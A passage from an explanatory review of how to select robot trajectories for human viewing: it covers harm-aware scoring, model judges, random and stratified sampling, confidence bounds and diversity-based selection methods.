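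The navigation test compared three controllers. The first was a planner that grows a tree of random paths until a branch reaches the goal. The second was a neural network trained to copy smoothed versions of the planner's paths. The third pulled the robot straight towards the goal and bent its motion around obstacles.

When the researchers searched for nearly straight journeys, the neural network mostly passed the obstacles on the left, although nothing in its design favoured one side. Repeated searches gave the same result, so they attributed the bias to chance imbalances in the training data or the training itself. The network also tended to pass very close to obstacles, because the smoothing had made the demonstrations it learned from do the same. Measuring only success would not have revealed these small clearances, which could lead to collisions on a real robot with imprecise motors.

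In the other test, a simulated arm with seven joints reached under a T-shaped divider on a table, for targets on either the left or the right. The controller that bends its motion around obstacles succeeded less than 15% of the time, although it always succeeded when it steered the gripper alone. To find the cause, the researchers searched for targets where the gripper finished closest to its goal, and all of these were on the left. The controller kept the gripper clear of the divider but did not account for the forearm and elbow, which caught on the edges more often on the right because of how the arm is built. Widening the safety margin around the divider's edges to 20 cm greatly improved the success rate and removed the difference between the sides. Because there were so many failures, a sample of the worst runs would probably have included both sides and hidden the pattern.

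These findings came from researchers who knew the controllers well and looked at plots of many trajectories at once. *RoCUS* includes no user study, so its claim to improve people's mental models remains untested. Someone who has time for only three clips would still need a rule for picking them from thousands of samples. All the experiments were run in simulation. The search also covers only what the prior contains, so if the engineer's simulated kitchens have no glass jugs, sampling will never produce trajectory G.

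### Successful rollouts that did damage

Success is the metric people record most often, but it is a poor filter. In the real-robot test in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, the baseline selected 60 trajectories as training data, ranking them by predicted quality rather than success. Of these, 45 completed the task, but ten of the 45 were not clean because of a collision or some other fault. Filtering the selections for success would have kept all ten.

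A much larger collection shows the same gap. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) applied one set of labels to 2,301 real-world recordings from 23 sources and 15 types of robot. The robots completed the task in 58% of the recordings, but 38.9% of those successes involved a harmful event, a repeated attempt at some step, or both. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced the labels, and people reviewed about half of the recordings, so the percentages may not be exact.

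The original datasets defined "failure" differently. One grouped failures together with rollouts in which the robot had recovered and finished the task, while another could label a dropped object as an error even if the robot went on to complete the task. Selecting "all failures" from a mixed pool therefore selects different behaviour from each dataset.

Navasardyan and colleagues replace the single success label with a score from 0 to 5:

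score = base − harm − retries − unrecoverable

The base score is 5 for a completed task and 4 times the share of milestones reached for an incomplete one. Minor harm subtracts 0.5 points and severe harm subtracts 2. One or two retries subtract 0.5, and three or more subtract 1. A failure that the robot could not have continued from without help subtracts another point. A rollout that completes the task or reaches any milestone scores at least 1.

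The score's weights are explicit, so anyone can check how it ranks rollouts. Suppose that carrying the mug has four milestones: grasp, lift, carry and place. A robot that delivers the mug but smashes the jug on the way gets 5 − 2 = 3, and one that brings the mug to the shelf and then stops without breaking anything gets 4 × ¾ = 3. The two tie, though an auditor would want to see the first rollout well before the second. The paper acknowledges that safety-critical uses may need other weights. The score also counts only the worst harm in a rollout, so smashing three jugs lowers the score no more than smashing one. Trajectory G would get a full 5, the same as A, because a near miss harms nothing.

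Two people separately compared 200 pairs of recordings. The score agreed with them 80% of the time on average, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time. Some disagreements arose because the viewers had overlooked a brief retry or harmful event, and in those cases the labels were probably a better guide than the viewers' overall impressions.

The researchers also used the score to choose training data for a simulated robot that puts objects in a basket. They disturbed many of the original rollouts to produce errors and recoveries. The table shows how often the robot succeeded, and how often it caused harm, after training on a small and a large set.

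| Training rollouts | Success, 12,000 steps | Harm, 12,000 steps | Success, 47,000 steps | Harm, 47,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% | 47.2% | 99.0% | 30.7% |
| Successful ones only | 91.4% | 40.1% | 98.2% | 32.5% |
| Highest scores | 95.9% | 31.9% | 99.2% | 30.4% |

When data was scarce, choosing rollouts by score reduced harm far more than choosing by success, but with four times as much data, random selection did almost as well as choosing by score. The experiment selected rollouts for a robot to imitate, and no person watched them. A person looking for danger would start with the worst-scoring rollouts, and no study covered here has measured how much that helps.

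A high success rate cannot replace a measure of safety. Wan and colleagues report that, in the benchmarks so far that check safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

### Showing the numbers beside the video

Metrics can also help after selection by directing the viewer's attention. For *FARPLS*, 12 people compared 36 pairs of recordings of an arm moving a can, then explained their decisions. All of them said their main criterion was either safety or efficiency. But they overlooked details, and at first they didn't know what was normal for this robot. One participant thought it essential not to knock the can over, because the robot might then be unable to grasp it. He changed his priorities after seeing the robot push the can down and pick it up anyway. Contact force and power use can't be seen on video, but participants said they would consider them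 if they had the figures.

The finished system highlights the metrics on which a trajectory differs most from the average and marks the matching moments in the video. In a study with 42 people, who each judged 105 pairs, its users labelled more consistently than users of an ordinary interface and found it easier to notice relevant details. They also took significantly longer, so they would cover fewer trajectories in the same viewing time. They did not report significantly more mental effort.

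However, highlighting what is unusual can miss a problem that all the trajectories share. If every trajectory in a pool passes 4 cm from something fragile, 4 cm is the average and nothing stands out. Showing a fixed safety limit next to the average would reveal the problem.

People can prefer the clip with the lower reward even when the rewards are on the screen. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated arm opening a window. The interface showed each clip's total reward as a reference for close calls. In an example pair, and in others like it, most labellers preferred the clip with the lower reward, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

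Pairs like these are especially useful for a viewer who teaches the robot, because they show where the metric fails to capture what people want. A system that showed only the best-scoring trajectories would rarely produce them. But when a jerky motion looks worse to an auditor than a smooth one that presses far too hard, the force reading should count for more than the auditor's impression.

### Unmeasured harm and faulty measurements

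A list of metrics covers only the harms somebody thought of. Clearance in the invented pool excludes objects the robot has to touch, so it would not show that the gripper had cracked the mug. Peak force would show this if the robot has a force sensor. None of the seven metrics detects spilled coffee, a scratched table or a frightened child.

A success check can be wrong in a similar way. Wan and colleagues note that many such checks test only the final state, so a rollout can pass the check and still fail the task. If the condition is "mug on shelf", a robot passes even if it empties the mug onto the floor on the way to the shelf.

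These checks also work best in simulation, where the exact position of every object is available. A real robot has to estimate positions from its sensors, and glass is particularly hard to detect because depth cameras often measure the distance to whatever is behind it. In trajectory G, such a camera could miss the jug and record the clearance to some other obstacle instead, so the ranking would put the trajectory among the uneventful ones.

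Selecting the trajectories with the most extreme measurements favors those with large random errors. Suppose 1,000 rollouts all have a true clearance of 30 cm, and the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The lowest reading will typically be about 14 cm. An auditor who watched the ten rollouts with the lowest readings would see ten harmless runs for which the sensor read too low. Measuring clearance again with a second sensor, or recomputing it from the video before anyone watches, would remove most of these. A constant error, such as one caused by a camera mounted 3 cm out of place, leaves the ranking mostly intact but puts trajectories on the wrong side of a threshold.

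### When a model judges the outcome

Robots have no sensor for many kinds of harm, so developers increasingly use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, to judge what happened. The model's accuracy depends heavily on how it receives the evidence. In the 500-rollout benchmark in *RoboLineage*, a model given only the video judged the outcome correctly 78.4% of the time. The full system, which also takes notes during the rollout and examines the final state separately, reached 96.0%. Without the separate examination of the final state, accuracy fell to 89.0%. Human annotators agreed with one another 97.0% of the time before they settled on a consensus.

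Experts had rejected 194 of the rollouts as training data. The simple method accepted 16.0% of these, about 31 rollouts, and the full system accepted 2.1%, about four. Judges of this kind can go wrong when two objects look alike, something blocks the camera, the recording doesn't show the end of the task, or the written description of success doesn't fit the task.

Judging harm is much harder than judging success. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 11 models on their recordings. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whether the robot completed the task but only 57.1% on the severity of harm, where guessing among the three levels would give 33%. It classified over 93% of the harmless recordings correctly but only 34.1% of those with severe harm. A harm label counted as correct only if the model also placed the event within about three seconds of the right moment,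 so in some of the errors the model may have detected the harm but got the time wrong. In others, it may have labeled severe harm as minor. An auditor could still use many of these labels if the rule selects every rollout with any suspected harm and shows the whole recording.

Overall accuracy hides this weakness because most rollouts are harmless. If 20 of 1,000 rollouts involve severe harm, a judge that calls everything harmless is right 98% of the time. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately and stating which kind of recording the judge was tested on. In one case they describe, a judge was eight percentage points less accurate on computer-generated video of a set of tasks than on real recordings of the same tasks.

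People who watch the rollouts a judge flagged will soon notice its false alarms, because those videos show nothing wrong. They will find the harmful rollouts it missed only if they also watch some that it didn't flag.

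## Random selection and what it can tell the viewer

The simplest fair way to choose among the rollouts that a judge didn't flag is to pick them at random. In a *uniform random sample*, every trajectory in the pool has the same chance of selection. Many of the clips will be dull, but a viewer can use them to estimate how often the robot fails, which is impossible from only the most uncertain or most dangerous rollouts.

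### Why the errors average out

The eight-trajectory pool contains one failure, H, so its failure rate is 12.5%. Of the 56 possible sets of three trajectories, 21 include H and show a failure rate of 33.3%. The other 35 show no failures. The average over all 56 is (21 × 33.3% + 35 × 0%) / 56 = 12.5%, the true rate. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*. An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong for a single set, and here it is wrong for every set, because three clips cannot show a rate of 12.5%.

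Trajectory G, the near miss, is also in 21 of the 56 sets, so three random picks include it 37.5% of the time. Selecting by lowest clearance always finds it, while selecting by disagreement never does. Random selection is a mediocre way to find any particular problem, but it gives every problem in the pool some chance of appearing, including those that no metric measures.

### The first few and the best few

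Unlike a random sample, a hand-picked set doesn't let the viewer estimate how well the robot usually performs. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't yet do. The viewer can't correct for this without knowing how many attempts there were and why the one shown was chosen.

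Early rollouts often share a room, operator or time of day, so the first few recordings can be unrepresentative even though showing them seems more honest. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) compares the first six rollouts with random draws of six, using 50 rollouts of each of 54 task variants. The average score over all 2,700 was 34.59. Ten thousand random draws of six rollouts per variant also averaged 34.59, and 95% of them fell between 30.65 and 38.51. The first six recorded averaged 36.55, which is about two points too high but well within the random range, so the order of recording may have done no harm here. In the Pac-Man study, the first clips misled people about which player was better. A viewer who has only the first six rollouts can't tell whether they are misleading.

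People can also bias a sample by choosing when to stop. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated a comparison between an old and a new policy that were equally good. A program checked the results after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, and accepted the new policy as soon as a standard test favoured it. This happened in 16.1% of the simulations, about three times the error rate the test should have had. To avoid this problem, people can fix the number of rollouts in advance or use a test designed for early stopping. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one such test that needs up to 32% fewer trials.

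Missing results raise the same problem. On RoboArena, a benchmark in which volunteers compare pairs of policies, some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* If a team is more likely to stop when the policy it favours is losing, the completed evaluations are no longer a random sample.

### How much a clean sample proves

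Suppose a viewer watches n random rollouts and none of them fails. If the robot's true failure rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n randomly selected trajectories contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the robot's failure rate is close to 3/n for n above about 30. A robot that fails more often than the bound would produce a sample with no failures less than 5% of the time.

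| Random rollouts, none of which fails | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing an event that occurs in 1% of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 26% | 9.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |

Ten successful deliveries in a row are therefore compatible with a robot that drops a quarter of its mugs. Published bounds can differ slightly depending on how they are calculated. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an upper limit of 28% on the success rate after no successes in ten trials, and the same limit applies to the failure rate after no failures. This is higher than 26% mainly because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

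When some rollouts fail, the success rate is more uncertain than most people expect. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that with ten trials, the 95% interval is about 30 points either side of a success rate near 50%, and about 19 points either side of one near 90%. A hundred trials reduce these margins to about 10 and 6 points. Robot papers typically report 10 to 20 rollouts, but *PhAIL* (2026), which presents a real-robot benchmark, calculates that a margin of five points takes about 380, more than almost anyone will watch. A viewer who only needs to know whether the robot usually works can watch far fewer, but a small sample can't show which of two good robots is better.

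### Ten kitchens or ten attempts in one kitchen

The calculation above assumes that the rollouts are independent, but robot trials often aren't. *Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons. A viewer learns less about kitchens in general from ten recordings made in one kitchen than from ten made in different kitchens.

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, worked out how much less. They draw K scenes at random, let the robot attempt each task J times in every scene, and average the results. The variance of the estimated success rate is

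(σ² + B/J) / K

Here σ² measures how much the robot's true success rate varies from scene to scene, and B measures the luck in individual attempts. More attempts per scene shrink only the second term, so the variance can't fall below σ²/K.

Suppose a robot succeeds 70% of the time on average, and its success rate varies between kitchens with a standard deviation of 30 points. Then σ² is 0.09 and B, for a single task, is 0.12. Spreading a hundred rollouts over ten kitchens gives a standard error of 10 points, while spreading them over a hundred kitchens reduces it to 4.6 points for the same amount of video.

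Gläßer and colleagues tested two mobile robots, a Spot and a Stretch, in two laboratories. The robots had to open doors and drawers in shelving units that a program had configured at random. Across all scenes, Spot opened 88% of drawers and Stretch opened 64%. But Spot opened only 65% on one small subset of scenes, and Stretch opened 71% on another. Someone who had seen only those two subsets would have ranked the robots in the wrong order.

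Starting positions matter as much as rooms do. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compares two policies for folding a shirt from five starting arrangements. Their overall success rates were similar, at 72% and 80%. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so a tester who gave each policy different arrangements could easily have found a large but false difference between them. A viewer choosing between two robots should see both in the same randomly drawn scenes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the sample size for claims about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects, however many times the robot handles each.

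Spreading the budget over many scenes teaches the viewer little about any one of them. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports three identical runs of 51 tasks, with 30, 30 and 31 successes, but 20 of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. One recording per task would have given a good estimate of the total number of successes without reliably showing which tasks the robot can do.

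### Watching more of the suspicious rollouts

A viewer can favour suspicious rollouts and still estimate the overall failure rate if each rollout has a known chance of being selected. In *stratified sampling*, a program divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws rollouts at random from each.

Suppose an automatic judge has flagged 10 of 100 rollouts. The viewer watches all ten and finds four failures, then watches 10 of the 90 unflagged rollouts, drawn at random, and finds one. Five failures in 20 clips make a raw rate of 25%, which is too high because flagged rollouts make up half of the clips but only a tenth of the pool. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by dividing each result by the chance that the clip had of selection. Every flagged rollout was certain to appear, so it counts once. Each unflagged rollout had a chance of 10/90, so it counts nine times:

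(4 × 1 + 1 × 9) / 100 = 13%

Nine of the estimate's 13 percentage points come from a single clip, the one unflagged failure in the draw. The estimate would have been 4% if the draw had contained no unflagged failures and 22% if it had contained two. *LLMs as MDP Designers* gives a 95% interval from 2% to 40% for one failure in ten trials. Applying that interval to the 90 unflagged rollouts puts the overall failure rate between about 6% and 40%.

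The mixed selection can also estimate this rate less precisely than a uniform sample. If the pool contains 13 failures, nine of them unflagged, the standard error is about 8 points, compared with about 7 for 20 clips drawn uniformly. The viewer would see about five failures instead of two or three, so the mixed selection would suit an auditor but not a buyer. With a better judge that left only one failure among the 90 unflagged rollouts, the mixed selection would still show more failures and would also have the lower standard error, about 3 points against 4. Work on image and text classifiers suggests a similar dependence on the data. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that stratification has helped substantially on structured benchmarks but often only marginally on noisy or very unbalanced data.

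Weighted results also need their own confidence bounds. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) explains that a weighted outcome is no longer a yes or no, so the usual formulas for success rates don't apply. If all 20 clips in the example had been clean, the formula for a clean sample with n = 20 would give a bound of 14% on the failure rate. But only ten of the clips come from the 90 unflagged rollouts, and as many as 22 of those rollouts could still be failures.

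Strata don't have to depend on a judge. Gläßer and colleagues suggest separate estimates for doors, top drawers and bottom drawers, because some are systematically harder than others. A program can also spread starting positions evenly over the available space, as *Mulligan* (2026) does, whereas purely random positions might bunch together by chance.

### When failures are very rare

Uniform sampling is impractical for showing failures of a robot that almost never fails. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts. A uniform sample would contain roughly one failure per 2,800 rollouts, which at twenty seconds each is more than 15 hours of video.

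He and colleagues trained a small network to predict which situations are risky, ran those more often, and weighted each result by P/q, where P is the situation's normal probability and q is the probability that the program selects it. If the program selects a patch of rough ground ten times as often as the robot would normally meet it, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimated failure rate stays unbiased only if every situation that can occur has some chance of selection, so part of the selection remains uniform. A rule that shows only flagged rollouts breaks this condition, and weighting cannot correct the resulting bias.

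Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the earlier example, ten of the 20 clips have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 9, so the effective size is 100² / 820, or about 12. He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials on a real arm that had to put a banana on a plate, and the effective size was again about 12. The effective size can understate the precision if most failures occur where the network predicts them. The estimated failure rate of the original policy was 11.2%, with an interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. That interval came from resampling the same 50 trials, so it can't reflect a heavily weighted failure that didn't occur in any of them.

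### Successes and failures in their true proportion

A program that has the outcome of every rollout can calculate the failure rate without sampling, but a representative selection can still help people form an accurate mental model. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, tested this with 26 university staff and students, who taught a simulated robot to navigate a grid to one of two goals.

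Participants steered the robot through five demonstrations at a time. The robot learned a policy from these, and the program simulated it from different starting squares. One group then watched five animated trajectories, with successes and failures in the same ratio as in all the simulations. The other group got no such feedback until the end, although both groups could see the percentage of squares from which the robot reached a goal. Teaching ended when that percentage passed 95% or after ten rounds, unless the participant wanted to continue.

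Everyone who saw the animations taught the robot to reach a goal from every square, but four people in the other group never did. The animations also led to significantly better performance per demonstration. In the final tests, people who had seen the animations correctly predicted the robot's move from an average of 4.0 of five random squares, compared with 3.3 for those who hadn't. For the robot's destination, the averages were 4.8 and 3.9, though these exclude six people because of a data processing error. One participant who didn't see the animations gave up because the percentage had stopped changing. Several who did see them said they showed which side of the grid needed more teaching.

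The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were, how well they thought they understood the robot or how demanding they found the task. Those who saw the animations were no more certain of their predictions overall, though they were more certain about the final destinations.

This is good evidence that watching the robot helps people teach it, but weak evidence for showing outcomes in proportion, because the comparison group saw no trajectories during teaching. Uniform random trajectories, or five failures, might have worked as well or better. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trajectories from places the teacher had already covered or had chosen did not significantly improve teaching, while trajectories that showed how far the robot could generalise did. That suggests the choice of trajectories matters, but it isn't evidence for proportional sampling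 in particular.

The proportions were also only approximate. The program rounded the number of failures up, so a robot that failed from 5% of squares would show one failure in five clips, four times the true share. This is probably an advantage for a teacher, who needs to correct the remaining failures, but a buyer who assumed the clips showed the true failure rate would think the robot much worse than it was. The program also counted any trajectory that ended at a goal the teacher had demonstrated as a success, even if the robot should have gone to the other goal, so a viewer could see five "successes" that included a mistake.

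For the eight-trajectory pool, the same rule always shows H, because one failure in eight rounds up to one clip in three. It picks the other two clips from the seven successes, so G has a 29% chance of appearing.

### When the robot moves to a new place

A random sample describes the conditions it came from. If the robot's new home has the same conditions in different proportions, the owner can recalculate the failure rate from separate results for each condition. Suppose 90% of the pool comes from tidy kitchens, where the robot fails 2% of the time, and 10% from cluttered ones, where it fails 20%. The failure rate in the pool is 3.8%. In a home where the kitchen is cluttered half the time, it would be 11%.

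This doesn't work for conditions that the pool lacks, and people may not notice that anything has changed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues repeated their shirt-folding tests after a reorganisation of the laboratory, with the same policy and four of the same starting arrangements. From those arrangements, the policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before the reorganisation, but it failed in all eight afterwards. If the success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures would have been about 1 in 4,000. A few rollouts are enough to reveal a change this large, so it makes sense to run and watch a handful in the new home before relying on an estimate from the old one.

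## Selecting by similarity: variety, duplicates and comparable pairs

A random draw can waste much of the viewer's time on repeats. Trajectories A, B, C and D in the invented pool are nearly identical successes, and half of the 56 possible sets of three contain at least two of them. A program that measures how similar two trajectories are can avoid repeats and show more kinds of behaviour in the same time. The same measurements help it find pairs of clips that a person can compare.

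### Four measures of distance

*Point-by-point Euclidean distance* is the average of ‖xₜ − yₜ‖ over all steps, where xₜ and yₜ are the gripper's positions at step t in two recordings. It is quick to compute, but the recordings must have the same length, and a short delay in one makes identical movements look different. For example, if the gripper moves along a line through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 in one recording, and waits a step before moving in the other, passing through 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the positions are 1 apart at three of the five steps. The average distance is therefore 0.6, although the gripper follows the same path in both.

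*Dynamic time warping* removes the delay by letting one step of a recording match several steps of the other. The program fills in a table whose entry D(i, j) is the lowest total cost of matching the first i steps of one recording to the first j steps of the other:

D(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

In the example, both zeros in the second recording match the single zero in the first, and the total distance is zero. The method also works on clips of unequal length, which is why Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) use it in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But it largely ignores timing, so an arm that moves past the jug at full speed and one that slowly follows the same path come out almost identical. It is also slow, since comparing two recordings of 600 steps requires a table with 360,000 entries, and the dataset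 in *FARPLS* contains more than ten million pairs.

*Distance between summary features* reduces each trajectory to a few numbers, such as time and clearance, and measures the distance between those numbers. Amir and Amir suggest the same approach for comparing single states. The method is fast and easy to explain, but somebody has to choose the features and decide how much weight to give each one.

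With *distance in a learned representation*, a neural network makes that choice. A variational autoencoder, for example, learns to compress a clip into a short list of numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct the clip. *VARIQuery* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2023) uses one to select preference queries. According to *EnQuery* (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024), it looks for trajectories that are far apart in the compressed space.

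Such a network keeps whatever helps with the reconstruction, so a wide swing of the elbow may matter more than a few centimetres of clearance. If its input contains only the robot's own joints, the jug has no effect. Mu, Hu and colleagues also train their representation, CLARIFY, on people's preferences. This training moves two clips apart when people clearly prefer one. That helps with choosing queries, but the distances then reflect only the differences that people have already judged.

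### Spreading the selection across the pool

*Farthest-first selection* starts with any trajectory, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already selected. The table shows the steps for the eight-trajectory pool, starting from A and using time in seconds and clearance in centimetres as coordinates.

| Trajectory | Distance from A | Distance from H | Distance from the nearer of the two |
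|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.2 | 40.2 | 2.2 |
| C | 2.2 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| D | 5.4 | 38.3 | 5.4 |
| E | 16.4 | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| F | 18.4 | 25.2 | 18.4 |
| G | 36.1 | 41.7 | 36.1 |

H is 41.8 from A, farther than any other trajectory, so the program picks it second. It picks G third, because G is about twice as far as F from the trajectories already picked. The viewer sees an ordinary success, the failure and the near miss. The program picks G and H whichever trajectory it starts from.

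With time as the only coordinate, the program picks A, H and F. It leaves out G, the near miss, because G took only three seconds longer than A, while F took 14 seconds longer. G is also left out if the program uses both coordinates but records clearance in metres, because the difference in clearance between A and G shrinks from 36 to 0.36. Engineers usually prevent this by dividing each coordinate by its range or standard deviation, and either would return G to the selection. But this gives the coordinates roughly equal weight, and an auditor may care far more about clearance than about time.

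Once the viewer has watched A, H and G, every other trajectory in the pool is within 18.4 of one they have seen. Farthest-first selection keeps the largest distance from any trajectory to its nearest watched one to at most twice the minimum possible with the same number of selections. This guarantee holds only if the distance between two trajectories never exceeds the sum of their distances to a third, a condition that dynamic time warping can violate.

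The method selects trajectories with faulty measurements, as ranking by a single metric does. If a clock error had given B a time of 6,000 seconds, B would have come second.

*Clustering* sorts the pool into groups of similar trajectories, and the program shows one from each. The common k-means method looks for k groups whose members lie as close as possible to their group's average. With three groups and the same two coordinates, the best solution puts A to F together and G and H each in a group of its own. D is closest to the average of the large group, so the viewer watches D, G and H. The program can also report that D represents six of the eight trajectories, so the viewer doesn't conclude that near misses and failures make up two thirds of the robot's runs.

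Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested clustering with human participants in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*. In one computer game, a person and two robots had to cross the same space without colliding. The researchers simulated 500 runs from slightly different starting conditions, clustered them, and chose the number of clusters by how well separated they were. This gave three strategies, each represented by the run at the centre of its cluster. In a second game, a person and a robot had to open doors for each other in a maze.

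Before their first game, participants watched a plain video of one strategy, saw captioned images of its key moments, watched a video that paused at those moments, or saw nothing. The analysis covered 43 people. In the crossing game, those who watched a plain video finished their first game significantly faster than those who saw nothing. In the maze, only the versions with key moments and captions gave a significant improvement. No version helped people in a later game with a robot that followed a random strategy, perhaps because everybody had practised by then. The study shows that seeing a typical run can help people coordinate with a robot. It does not show that clustering is a better way to choose a run than random selection, because nobody watched randomly chosen videos.

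Hierarchical clustering does not require fixing the number of groups in advance. It starts with each clip as its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, which produces a tree. A viewer can stop at three large groups or open one to see what it contains. Kompatscher and colleagues compared this with two common ways of flattening the data into a scatter plot and grouping the points. In ten test cases, the tree's groups were significantly more uniform in true reward, although the similarity measure, dynamic time warping, did not use the reward.

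A *determinantal point process* selects at random but favours varied sets. The program first gives every pair of trajectories a similarity s between 0 and 1. The weight of a set of three is then the determinant of their similarity table:

weight = 1 + 2 × s₁₂ × s₁₃ × s₂₃ − s₁₂² − s₁₃² − s₂₃²

Three completely different trajectories have a weight of 1, and any set with two identical ones has a weight of 0. For the invented pool, suppose s = exp(−d²/200), where d is the distance in time and clearance. The set A, G and H has a weight of almost exactly 1 and the set A, B and C has a weight of about 0.0002, so the program is more than 4,000 times as likely to draw the first set. Engineers can also multiply in a quality score for each trajectory, such as its importance, to favour varied sets of important trajectories.

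This method has some chance of selecting any set without exact duplicates, whereas farthest-first selection always returns the same set from a given starting point. The program can calculate each trajectory's chance of selection, so inverse-probability weighting still works, though the few selected clips of common behaviour will have large weights.

### Variety among important moments

Ranking moments by importance can fill a summary with near-duplicates. If the household robot passes the jug in most of its runs, the five most important moments may all show the same part of the kitchen. Amir and Amir designed HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to prevent this.

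Once its list is full, ordinary HIGHLIGHTS compares each new moment with the least important one on the list. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it with the most similar one and replaces that moment only if the new one is more important. Suppose the list contains a difficult grasp with a score of 12 and four different moments with scores above 50, including a pass beside the jug with a score of 58. If the robot then passes the jug again with a score of 57, HIGHLIGHTS drops the grasp and shows both passes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new pass with the earlier one and keeps the grasp, because 57 is lower than 58.

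This rule helps keep variety that is already on the list but does little to add more. If the first five moments all show the jug and score above 50, a grasp that scores 12 can't replace any of them, however different it is. The order in which situations come up in the simulation can therefore affect the summary.

In the experiment, 48 people compared the three Pac-Man players from summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, by HIGHLIGHTS and at random. The hardest comparison was between the players trained for 200 and 400 games, whose average scores were closest. The odds of choosing the better player of these two were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS, which would raise a 50% chance to 81%. The difference was not significant on the other two comparisons. Participants did worse on the hardest pair with ordinary HIGHLIGHTS than people in the first experiment had, but the advantage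 of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the data from both experiments.

Participants' explanations suggest why variety mattered for that pair. Many mentioned a clip of the weaker player getting caught or the better player eating ghosts. When two players behave alike most of the time, a single clip of a different situation can be enough to choose between them. The more varied summaries also made participants more confident about the easiest comparison, although they did not choose significantly better there.

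### Conditions the viewer hasn't seen yet

A selection can't be more varied than its pool, so Frost and colleagues had a second policy lead the robot to unusual places before handing back control. They could have placed the robot directly anywhere in the simulation, but some of those positions would have been impossible for it to reach.

The benefit was limited. In one task, participants had to recognise which of three videos showed the robot's behaviour from a new starting room. Those who had watched ten wide-coverage trajectories chose correctly 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing, compared with 15% for those who had watched ten critical-state trajectories and 4% for those who had watched ten random ones. Each group had only ten people. In the other task, predicting whether the robot would succeed, the three groups were right 69%, 64% and 63% of the time, with no significant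 difference.

People who saw the narrow selections scored far below chance, which suggests that the selections misled them. The robot usually succeeded from its old starting room and failed from the new one, and one of the three videos showed a policy that always succeeded. People who had only seen the robot start in the old room probably chose that video. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed a robot that does well in one situation does well everywhere. People who saw the wide-coverage clips seem to have held this assumption less strongly, but without learning what the robot would do instead.

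Varied conditions more clearly helped people who were teaching a robot. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019), 36 people at a plant nursery taught a robot arm to lift plants from a tray with 100 positions and drop them in a bin. They guided the arm by hand, in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. Nine people saw no attempts by the robot until a session ended. Another nine watched it repeat the task with the plant they had just used. A third group chose which plants the robot should try. The last group watched it try the four corners and the centre of the tray after every demonstration.

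Sena and Howard measured *teaching efficiency*, the share of positions the robot could handle divided by the number of demonstrations. A robot that handles 80 of the 100 positions after four demonstrations scores 20%. The table gives the average efficiency and the total counts for each group.

| What the teacher watched | Teaching efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Wrong plant demonstrated | Positions left unlearned |
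|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing during the session | 12.8% | 54 | 4 | 499 |
| The plant just taught | 13.9% | 51 | 0 | 619 |
| Plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 3 | 485 |
| Four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 3 | 827 |

Efficiency in the last group was significantly higher than in each of the others. Sena and Howard call this a 169% improvement, but it is really about 1.7 times the average of the other groups. The people who chose plants for themselves did little better than those who saw nothing, so teachers may not know which tests would reveal the gaps in a robot's skills. (Gu and colleagues' description of an earlier teaching experiment matches this one, so the two accounts probably aren't separate evidence.)

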